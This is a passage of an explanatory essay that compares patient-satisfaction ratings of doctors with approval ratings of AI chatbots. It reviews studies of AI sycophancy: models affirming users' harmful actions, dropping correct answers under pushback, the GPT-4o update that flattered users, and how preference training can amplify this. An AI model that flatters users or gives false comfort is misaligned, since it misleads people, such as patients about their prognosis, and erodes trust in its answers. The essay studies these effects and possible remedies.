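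| Most satisfied group compared with the least satisfied | Adjusted result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency department visit | 8% lower | 16% lower to no difference |
| Odds of a hospital admission | 12% higher | 2% to 23% higher |
| Total health spending | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% higher |
| Death rate | 26% higher | 5% to 53% higher |

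Only 3.8% of the people tracked died, so the last row means roughly 44 deaths per 1,000 people instead of 35. Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors may please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and treatments, some of which do harm. They argue that relaxing satisfaction incentives might help doctors "prioritize the benefits of truthful therapeutic discourse". Their examples of difficult subjects include drug abuse and the risks of unnecessary tests, but not prognosis.

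The finding about deaths is doubtful. In a commentary printed with the study and quoted in MetaFilter's *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, the doctor Brenda Sirovich objected that the 26% excess was far larger than the effects on care that were supposed to explain it. Death rates also did not rise with satisfaction as steadily as one would expect if pleasing patients were dangerous. Rates in the two middle groups were only 8% and 2% above those of the least satisfied, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

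Very ill people may simply depend on their doctors more and appreciate them more. Fenton and colleagues tested this by excluding people with poor self-rated health or at least three chronic diseases, about one in six participants, and the excess mortality grew to 44%. This is a fair reply, but their list of eight chronic diseases did not include cancer. A patient who was grateful to her oncologist and had a year to live could have counted as having no chronic disease, and the adjustments for her earlier care and general health would have only partly accounted for her illness.

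Other researchers have found that better ratings go with better outcomes. In its account of the dispute, the PCC reports that critics cited studies linking higher satisfaction with lower death rates in hospital. *Association Between Crowdsourced Health Care Facility Ratings and Mortality in US Counties* found that counties with lower-rated facilities had higher mortality, though a comparison of counties is weak evidence about individual patients. Among 5,135 older people with colorectal cancer, however, *Healthcare Experiences Are Associated with Colorectal Cancer Mortality but only for Specific Racial Groups* found a link only in some racial groups, with no consistent link across the population.

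The survey researcher Hays treats the idea that patients can be "satisfied to death" as misinformation, and argues that patients are the best source on how well doctors communicate. He is right that they are the best source on whether a doctor listened, but a score that correlates with good care overall could still reward doctors for giving false hope.

Fenton and colleagues also cite a study by Pham and colleagues (2009) that bears more directly on incentives because it concerns what doctors do when ratings affect their income, which the main study did not examine. Doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order discretionary services, such as advanced scans for new back pain. Practices that pay this way may differ in other respects, so the link doesn't prove that the pay arrangement led doctors to order more.

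### The pain questions

CMS has changed its hospital score once because of fears that it was affecting treatment. The score used to include two questions about pain, one on how often it was well controlled and the other on how often staff did everything they could to help. As opioid deaths rose, doctors and politicians complained that these questions encouraged hospitals to prescribe more of the drugs. CMS removed them from payment scoring from October 2017. It said it knew of no scientific studies linking the scores to opioid prescribing, but wanted to remove any financial pressure doctors might feel. None of the HCAHPS questions now listed for payment mentions pain.

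The evidence that the score had changed prescribing was mostly doctors' complaints and a plausible explanation. The higher drug spending in Fenton's study is consistent with that explanation, but it covered all prescription drugs and was measured before Medicare linked hospital pay to the survey. A regulator still took the concern seriously enough to act on it without proof.

The worry is less plausible for prognosis. An opioid could ease pain within the hour, and the patient then answered a scored question about pain relief. No scored question covers prognosis as directly, so CMS has nothing equivalent to remove. It could instead reward specific actions by doctors. The oncology model still gives 12 points for recording patients' pain levels and making a plan to treat the pain, whether or not the patients are pleased. A similar measure could record whether the doctor had asked each patient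 how much they wanted to know about their prognosis.

### Doctors were reluctant before the scores

Nobody has shown directly that pressure from ratings changes what doctors tell patients about their prognosis. The history suggests this pressure can't be the main reason for doctors' reluctance. In 1961, before Medicare existed, 90% of the Chicago doctors surveyed generally did not tell patients they had cancer. Some doctors told Lamont and Christakis in 1996 that they would give some patients inflated estimates, and the patients in the 2012 survey learned of their cancer between 2003 and 2005. Some private insurers may have been using ratings by then, but Medicare had not yet tied hospital payments to them. The Dutch doctors who steered conversations towards the treatment calendar worked in a different health system.

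Doctors have given other reasons for not being candid about prognosis, such as wanting to protect patients' hope or distrusting exact figures. A doctor with either motive might stay vague even if nobody rated her.

Tying pay to patients' ratings could still make doctors vaguer about cure than they already are, and researchers could test this. A group of cancer practices could introduce the pay change at different times, in random order, and record consultations before and after. If doctors became vaguer soon after their own practice switched, while doctors at practices still waiting to switch did not, the change would be the likely cause. The researchers would have to judge candor from the recordings rather than from what patients believed.

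## Whether people rate flattering AI higher

In the 2012 survey, patients rated their doctors, but nobody had recorded what the doctors said. Researchers who study AI systems can avoid this problem by randomly assigning the kind of answer each person gets, recording it in full, and then asking for a rating. Several teams have done this, mostly with personal quarrels and political questions, and people generally rated an AI that took their side higher than one that didn't.

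### What counts as sycophancy

An AI answer is sycophantic if it agrees with, praises or validates the user more than the facts warrant. Suppose a woman with metastatic colon cancer asks a chatbot whether chemotherapy will cure her. "I'm so sorry, but it won't" is warm but not sycophantic. If she says she knows it won't cure her, the chatbot can agree without being sycophantic, because the facts support her. Agreeing would be sycophantic, even in a flat tone, if she said she was going to beat the cancer.

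Sycophancy in people usually implies a motive, as when someone flatters the boss to get promoted. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) points out that AI sycophancy differs from the human kind, which is intentional. The definition of sycophancy used here, like that of candor, therefore depends only on what the answer contains.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, turn the idea of excess into a formula for praise. They score how much praise an answer contains, estimate how much the user deserved, and subtract:

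excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

If an answer scores 0.8 for praise and the user's work warranted 0.3, the excess is 0.5. If the answer scores 0.2, the excess is zero, so being too harsh doesn't count as negative flattery. The warranted amount rises with the quality of the work and falls with the ability expected of the user. "Great job" is fair when a five-year-old solves a simple sum but excessive when an engineer does. How much praise is warranted is partly a matter of taste, and two experienced schoolteachers who judged the same answers agreed only moderately. The standard is much clearer for the woman with colon cancer, because the medical evidence settles it.

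Most early research on AI sycophancy covered agreement with false claims, such as a user's statement that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, which is affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. An AI can flatter a user this way while contradicting them, as when a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the AI replies "You did what's right for you". Social sycophancy is harder to check than agreement with a false claim, because it is often hard to say whether someone behaved well in a quarrel.

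Warmth and sycophancy are separate in principle, but developers may find it hard to train an AI for one without getting some of the other. According to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), researchers retrained five AI models to sound warmer, and the warmer versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

### How often AI models take the user's side

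Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models: four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven with downloadable weights from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Another AI model classified each answer by whether it endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

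The models affirmed the Reddit users in 51% of cases and the harmful actions in 47%. On the advice questions, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher on average. The Decoder reports a range of 38 to 55 points.

The study's headline figure is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This appears to be an average of percentage-point gaps, and it understates the difference on everyday advice, where AI affirmed users more than twice as often as people did (about 87% versus 39%). But these rates exclude answers that neither endorsed nor rejected the action, which made up about 70% of the typical model's answers to advice questions. The human advice also came from newspaper-style columnists and the writers of popular Reddit replies, who may be blunter than a friend.

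These models are now old, but newer ones still flatter people. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 15% of answers from GPT-5.4 and 12% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was much more common in subjects without a clear right answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 42% on moral reasoning and about 1% on economics.

### Three experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how people respond to being affirmed. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported only two of them, with 1,604 people. In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dilemma taken from Reddit, then read an AI reply that either affirmed what they had done or sided with the forum's verdict. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied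 whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI that either validated them or didn't.

The table shows how much the validating answers changed people's responses, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Tone varied (804 people) | Supposed author varied (801) | Live chat (800) |
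|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the quality of flattering answers 9% higher in the first and third experiments and about 15% higher in the second. In the first and third, they were also 13% more inclined to return to the AI, and their trust in it was 6% to 9% higher. Their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship fell by 28%, 21% and 10% across the three experiments. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had received the unflattering answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of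 those who had received the flattering one.

The rise in quality ratings is real but modest. In the live chats, the average ratings work out at about 5.6 out of 7 for the validating AI and 5.1 for the other, so people who were told they had behaved badly still thought the answer was fairly good. Judging by the confidence interval, the gap is about a third of a standard deviation, somewhat smaller than the gap between the two doctors in the Houston videos. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who got the validating AI would give a higher rating than one who got the other AI about 59% of the time.

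The researchers randomly assigned the AI answers, so a tendency to give positive ratings can't explain these results, though it might explain the link in the 2012 survey. The participants' approval also couldn't have caused the flattery, because the researchers set each AI's behavior in advance.

Tone doesn't explain the results either, since a warm style on its own made no significant difference to quality ratings or to willingness to return. People rated the same words higher when they thought a person had written them, but they preferred validation whether they thought the author was a person or an AI. That is some reason to expect human advisers to face the same pressure to validate, though a stranger's written reply about a quarrel is very different from a consultation with an oncologist.

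Cheng and colleagues compared validation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because in practice people often took neutral answers as support. The experiments therefore can't show whether flattery raised the ratings or criticism lowered them. Another weakness is that nobody judged the conflicts participants brought to the live chats, whereas the forum had judged the Reddit posters to be in the wrong. Some participants had presumably behaved well, so the validating AI was correct about them.

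### Whether more flattery brings more approval

A study has to include an ordinary chatbot to tell whether flattery raises ratings or criticism lowers them. Naveed and Fain (2026) did so in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, which compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The ordinary one had no special instructions about style. They told the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits, hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it, and remain respectful. The "soft" sycophantic version looked for reasons to support the user and disagreed only gently, while the "hard" one put agreement ahead of accuracy.

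All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test, so the instructions hadn't reduced their general knowledge. They differed greatly once a simulated user began arguing for wrong answers. Naveed and Fain also showed them 1,591 pairs of accounts, each pair describing one conflict from opposite sides. The hard version told both parties that they were not at fault in 63% of pairs, compared with 25% for the default and 19% for the objective version. This test is useful because it can reveal indiscriminate validation without anyone having to decide who was right.

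Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions and rated that version on five-point scales. The last two columns of the table show differences from the default version.

| Version | Correct after repeated pushback | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Default | 60% | 0 | 0 |
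| Soft sycophantic | 45% | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Hard sycophantic | 9% | +0.03 | −0.12 |

People rated both sycophantic versions about the same as the default, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. They rated the objective version clearly lower than the default and trusted it less (by 0.52 points). With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from extra flattery. There also wasn't much room for one, since the default already averaged 4.4 out of 5 for satisfaction.

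Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on test questions and approval in separate conversations about policy, where there was often no correct answer, so their results don't show that people knowingly preferred the less accurate AI. The instructions for the objective version changed both how much it disagreed and how it phrased things. It may have sounded curt, so the low ratings could be a reaction to its tone or its disagreement.

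Participants ended up less confident in their opinion after 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% for the default, but they were no more likely to change their opinion. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written. Those with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, roughly twice as many as those with the soft one, but the final emails were no better.

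In an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people each discuss a relationship problem of their own with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or an unmodified popular model. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean account of the experiment, reports that people liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed replies. The unmodified model had much the same effects as the validating chatbot.

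In both experiments, an ordinary chatbot got about as much approval as a deliberately flattering one. So people seem to lower their ratings when challenged more than they raise them for extra flattery. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied friendliness and sycophancy separately among 224 people and found that sycophancy raised trust in a less friendly AI but lowered it in one that was already friendly. Cheng and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern, with validation raising people's trust in the AI's integrity less when the AI sounded warm.

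Hall and Hart's results also suggest that ratings depend heavily on the question asked. People would rate the validating bot higher if asked only whether they enjoyed the chat, but the challenging one higher if asked what they had learned. The oncologist Tony Back made a similar point about surveys of cancer patients. But people can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and Lee notes that the experiment did not test whether anyone went on to make better decisions.

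### What raters cannot see

Flattery does well partly because people don't recognize it. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the validating AI "objective", "fair" or "honest". *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three other experiments in which people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Similarly, patients who wrongly expect a cure don't know they are mistaken when they rate their doctors' explanations.

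A rating given straight after a chat also can't reflect what happens later. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of them lasting three weeks. As the title indicates, the harm was to people's dealings with one another, which people probably wouldn't think to count against a chatbot when rating its answer.

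It is unclear how far this applies to someone who asks an AI about a cancer prognosis. When a user asks about a quarrel, an AI that disagrees with them is also criticizing them, and people may rate it lower for that. Telling a patient that chemotherapy won't cure them isn't a criticism, so the drop in ratings might be smaller. It might also be larger, because the news is much worse than being told they owe a friend an apology. The Houston and Dutch video trials with doctors point in opposite directions.

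Researchers could test this by randomly giving people with a similar diagnosis one of three answers: a false hope of cure, a vague reply, or a plain statement that the drugs may add months but won't cure. All three should be equally warm, and the researchers would need to tell participants the truth before they left. Comparing ratings of the plain and vague answers would show how much candor lowers ratings when the AI has no better news to offer, while comparing the vague and false answers would show whether a falsehood raises them further.

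## Whether training on approval makes AI flatter its users

In the experiments on quarrels and policy questions, people tended to rate an AI lower when it challenged them. Such ratings change an AI's answers only if its developer trains it on them, as many developers do. In theory, this training can make an AI do almost every time what raters only modestly prefer. But several papers from 2026 trace much of the flattery to earlier stages of training, before anyone compares the AI's answers.

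### From comparisons to answers

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for training a model on people's preferences. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text (pretraining) and then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in a way that fits people's choices. They then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher.

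Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The formula is the logistic function of the reward difference. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

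In the last step, developers don't simply chase the highest reward. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and an AI that chased its scores too hard might give the same high-scoring answer every time. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, multiplied by a number called beta. The best the AI can then do is to follow this rule:

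new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / beta)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. A small beta weakens the penalty, so rewards count for more. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims for the same result but trains the AI directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

After watching the Houston videos, 57 patients preferred the more optimistic doctor, 22 preferred the less optimistic one, and 21 had no preference. If these had been choices between two answers from an AI, the reward gap between the answers would be ln(57/22), or about 0.95. This calculation ignores the patients with no preference and the effect of the order in which patients saw the videos. The table shows how often the trained AI would give the optimistic answer.

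| Beta | AI that gave it 50% of the time before training | AI that gave it 5% of the time before training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 26% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

If the AI starts out equally likely to give either answer, training with a beta of 1 makes it give the optimistic one 72% of the time, matching the 57 of 79 raters who preferred the optimistic doctor. With a beta of 0.1, it gives practically everyone the optimistic answer, including people like the 22 who preferred the other doctor. Training multiplies the odds of the optimistic answer by 2.6 at a beta of 1, but by 2.6 to the tenth power, or about 13,600, at 0.1, which is enough to outweigh almost any initial tendency toward the other answer.

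Without any penalty, the AI would always give the answer with the highest reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this "preference collapse", because minority preferences disappear. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a different penalty, under which the AI's answers would vary in the same proportions as the raters' preferences, but only for questions that have no single correct answer. That limit matters for prognosis because, if 28% of raters preferred the truth about a cure, an AI that told the truth 28% of the time would still mislead most patients.

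The example assumes that the two answers differ only in their optimism. Real answers differ in many ways, and raters also like accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases sycophancy on prompts where the user holds a false belief. Under weak optimization, sycophancy rises when answers that agree with the user receive a higher average reward than answers that correct them, and falls when they receive a lower one. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even when correcting answers receive a higher average reward.

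Raters can prefer agreement most of the time without training the AI to agree. Suppose an agreeing answer beats a correction by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons out of ten, but in the tenth the agreeing answer is so outrageous that it loses by 98 to 2. Agreement wins 54% of the votes overall. But rewards depend on the logarithm of the odds, so the one large loss outweighs the nine small wins, and agreeing answers get a slightly lower average reward. If a blatant promise of a cure disgusts raters, training could discourage such promises even though the same raters like milder reassurance.

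Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. For each of many factual questions, they had a user suggest a wrong answer, then scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreeing replies earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and corrections did on the rest. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, generating more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

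### What the early evidence showed

The view that human ratings cause sycophancy draws heavily on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They tested five AI assistants, all of which tended to adjust their answers to suit the user. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

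To find out whether raters had encouraged this, they took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human comparisons collected by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers also had an advantage.

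Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on a mixture of human and AI judgments. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, then compared the model's scores for a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and an answer that corrected the user. The agreeing answer scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, though for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The test favored agreement, because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. Still, candid answers did much better with an explanation, which is encouraging for anyone who has to deliver bad news.

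Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers generated up to 32 answers and kept the highest-scoring one, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's preference training, but the model was already sycophantic when that training began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause.

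### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback, which sometimes favors more agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

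Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because the small group of users who tried the update first seemed to like it. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it rewarded doctors for patient ratings and then used the same ratings to check whether the rewards had done harm.

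This is the best evidence from a widely used product that approval ratings can make an AI more sycophantic, because the developer knew what it had changed. But OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and published no figures that separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from that of the other changes. If its explanation is right, the main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy, so the problem was which signals OpenAI used and how heavily it weighted them.

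### Flattery that comes before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, object that researchers have often repeated the human-ratings explanation without measuring sycophancy at earlier stages of training. They measured it in three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. They tested how often each copy abandoned a correct answer when challenged, agreed with the user's stated opinion, or flattered a user who described a personal problem. Each cell in the table shows the percentages after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, and preference training.

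| Model | Abandoned a correct answer | Shared the user's opinion | Flattered about personal matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Flattery about personal matters, the kind most like false comfort, had already risen by 27 to 35 points during supervised fine-tuning, when the models were imitating example answers. The largest rise in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can verify, so raters' approval could not have caused it directly.

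Yang and colleagues point out a gap in their own argument. Larger AI models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had been through preference training, so raters' tastes could have reached the small models indirectly. They also used the models' internal activity to estimate how sycophantic each piece of training data was. In all three model families, the preferred answers scored as more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, which fits the earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues. However, the models had seen between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the most sycophantic datasets all came from fine-tuning.

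#### Giving way to a claim or to an objection

Some of the disagreement comes from treating different behaviors as one. If a man asks about his treatment and begins, "I think chemotherapy will cure me," an AI may defer to his claim. An AI may also correctly tell another man that chemotherapy won't cure him, then take back the answer when he replies, "That can't be right."

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that deferring to a user's claim and giving in to an unexplained objection have different origins. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions, measuring how strongly each model favored its answer and how far a user's remark shifted it. After pretraining alone, every model deferred to claims, and a professor swayed it more than a stranger who is usually wrong. But these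 pretrained models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. The finished models dropped more than half of their least certain correct answers, and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones.

Preference training did not consistently cause this problem either. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave way most after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew at every stage of training. These were fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the results may not apply to a long conversation about a scan.

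#### Preference training without human approval

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a case where preference training greatly increased sycophancy. OLMo 3 abandoned 12% of its correct answers when challenged before this training and 32% after it. But no human preference for flattery was involved. For about half of the comparisons, the developers had labeled a large model's answers as preferred and a tiny model's as rejected, assuming that the large model writes better. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give way to a user.

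When Blank and colleagues trained on those comparisons alone, the rate reached 35%, and when they swapped the labels, it fell to 0.6%. Yet the comparisons looked harmless. Only about 6% of both the preferred and the rejected answers agreed with a view the user had expressed. When just one of the two answers endorsed a false belief, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious comparisons didn't help, because the tendency was spread thinly across the set.

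Yang and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 and found that preference training raised its rate of abandoning correct answers by only 3.3 points. The difference from Blank and colleagues' result is probably due to the tests. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals escalated from a simple objection to citing sources, and the model abandoned correct answers about 60% of the time even before preference training. Blank and colleagues used short objections that had mostly failed to change the model's answers at first, which left more room for an increase.

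### How much raters reward agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, returned to the human comparisons, using an AI grader to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had studied, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathers judgments in five countries.

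Raters often favored agreement when the user was right, which is not sycophancy. When the user was wrong, the results depended on the dataset. For false claims about morals or relationships, raters in Chatbot Arena favored agreement by 23.4 points, but those in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that raters generally like agreement and so teach AI to flatter.

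A weak preference for agreeable answers is only partly reassuring, because training can magnify it. Ignoring ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the Anthropic comparisons. If the answers were otherwise equal, an AI that initially chose each one half the time would choose the agreeable one 97% of the time after training with a beta of 0.1. For Community Alignment, the figures are 52% and 73%. But real answers differ in other ways, and preference training lowered sycophancy in several of the comparisons by Yang and colleagues. One likely reason is that the training rewards accuracy as well as agreement.

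Developers also use AI judges instead of human raters, and the judges' instructions can accidentally favor flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage it, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had another AI write scoring rules for each. The rules for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. A small model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases after training on rules that emphasized these values, compared with 36.9% after training on rules that emphasized the opposite. When the values were chosen at random, emphasizing them sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

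That three-point effect is small, given that the researchers had looked for values likely to produce an effect. Across 14 finished models, placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points without further training.

### Changing what earns a reward

Shapira and colleagues propose reducing an answer's reward whenever it endorses a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the hypothetical example with the two doctors, the penalty would be 0.95 if the optimistic answer were false, exactly enough to cancel its advantage. They have not tested the penalty in full training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, including agreement that a vague answer only implies. It would also leave the AI as sycophantic as it was before preference training, which is a serious limit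 if most of the sycophancy arises earlier.

Developers could also change who does the rating. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate answers to their own prompts encourage sycophancy more than outsiders do, because a person with a mistaken belief will tend to reward an answer that agrees with it. Nobody has tested this directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative raters and rebalancing the comparisons so that answers that agree with the user aren't preferred where a correction is needed. For comparisons that AI models generate, Blank and colleagues suggest taking the preferred and rejected answers from models about equally sycophantic.

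An easier change is to add an instruction to the reward model's input. Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. The reward model then selected less sycophantic answers than it did without the request.

Other proposals would delay the rating. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should offer a version of their AI trained for users' long-term well-being, judged by later outcomes such as regret or progress towards a goal. OpenAI likewise promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are scarce and hard to link to a particular answer. Many patients with incurable cancer who were harmed by false hope would also be dead or too ill to reply, so late ratings would come mostly from those who had done unusually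 well.

### Doctors and AI systems compared

Patients who fill in a survey are rating conversations about their own illness. The closest equivalent for AI is the thumbs-up button, which lets users rate answers to their own questions. Much of the other preference data comes from paid workers or AI models judging someone else's exchange, so patient surveys are a better guide to the GPT-4o episode than to preference training in general.

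Patients' ratings of doctors and users' ratings of AI are most alike in that raters can't mark down a mistake they share, such as a patient's false expectation of a cure. Outside raters who lack the facts are not much better at catching mistakes. In a study by Sharma and colleagues, people without internet access usually chose an explained correction over a persuasive falsehood, but did so less reliably on harder topics. AI developers can address this by giving raters reference works or hiring oncologists to rate answers about cancer, but a hospital can't have experts answer its patient survey without losing the patient's point of view.

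Raters in both fields usually judge an answer before they know the outcome. Someone comparing two AI answers may decide within a minute, whereas the patients in the 2012 survey answered months after diagnosis, and some had presumably seen their disease get worse. An oncologist also sees the same patient again and has to face the results of what she said, while a chatbot's developer rarely finds out what happened. But delaying ratings until the outcome is known may help less than hoped, because viewers in the second Houston experiment held a bad outcome against both doctors about equally.

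Doctors and AI systems differ most in how strongly ratings shape what they say. Even where pay depends on patient scores, an oncologist can hardly tell from her scores whether candor lowered them. Preference training adjusts a model using large numbers of comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A single version of the model may then talk to millions of people, whereas a doctor who becomes vaguer affects only her own patients. A change in a model is also far easier to reverse than a change in a doctor. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o, and it could test both versions on identical questions.

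Doctors also have duties that don't depend on ratings, such as obtaining informed consent. In its account of GPT-4o, OpenAI cites a rule from its own guidelines, which discouraged sycophancy but did not prevent the release. A doctor's duties work somewhat like the penalty in preference training, since they hold her to a standard even when breaking it would win more approval. But the penalty only keeps an AI close to how it behaved before that training, whether or not it was honest then.

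Many doctors concealed cancer diagnoses long before Medicare paid hospitals for good ratings, and the models that Yang and colleagues tested were already sycophantic before preference training. In both fields, removing the reward for approval would leave much of the older habit in place. Doctors mostly stopped concealing the diagnosis because their profession changed its view of what patients should know. The equivalent for AI would be to change the example answers that models imitate, so that they show how to give bad news plainly and kindly.
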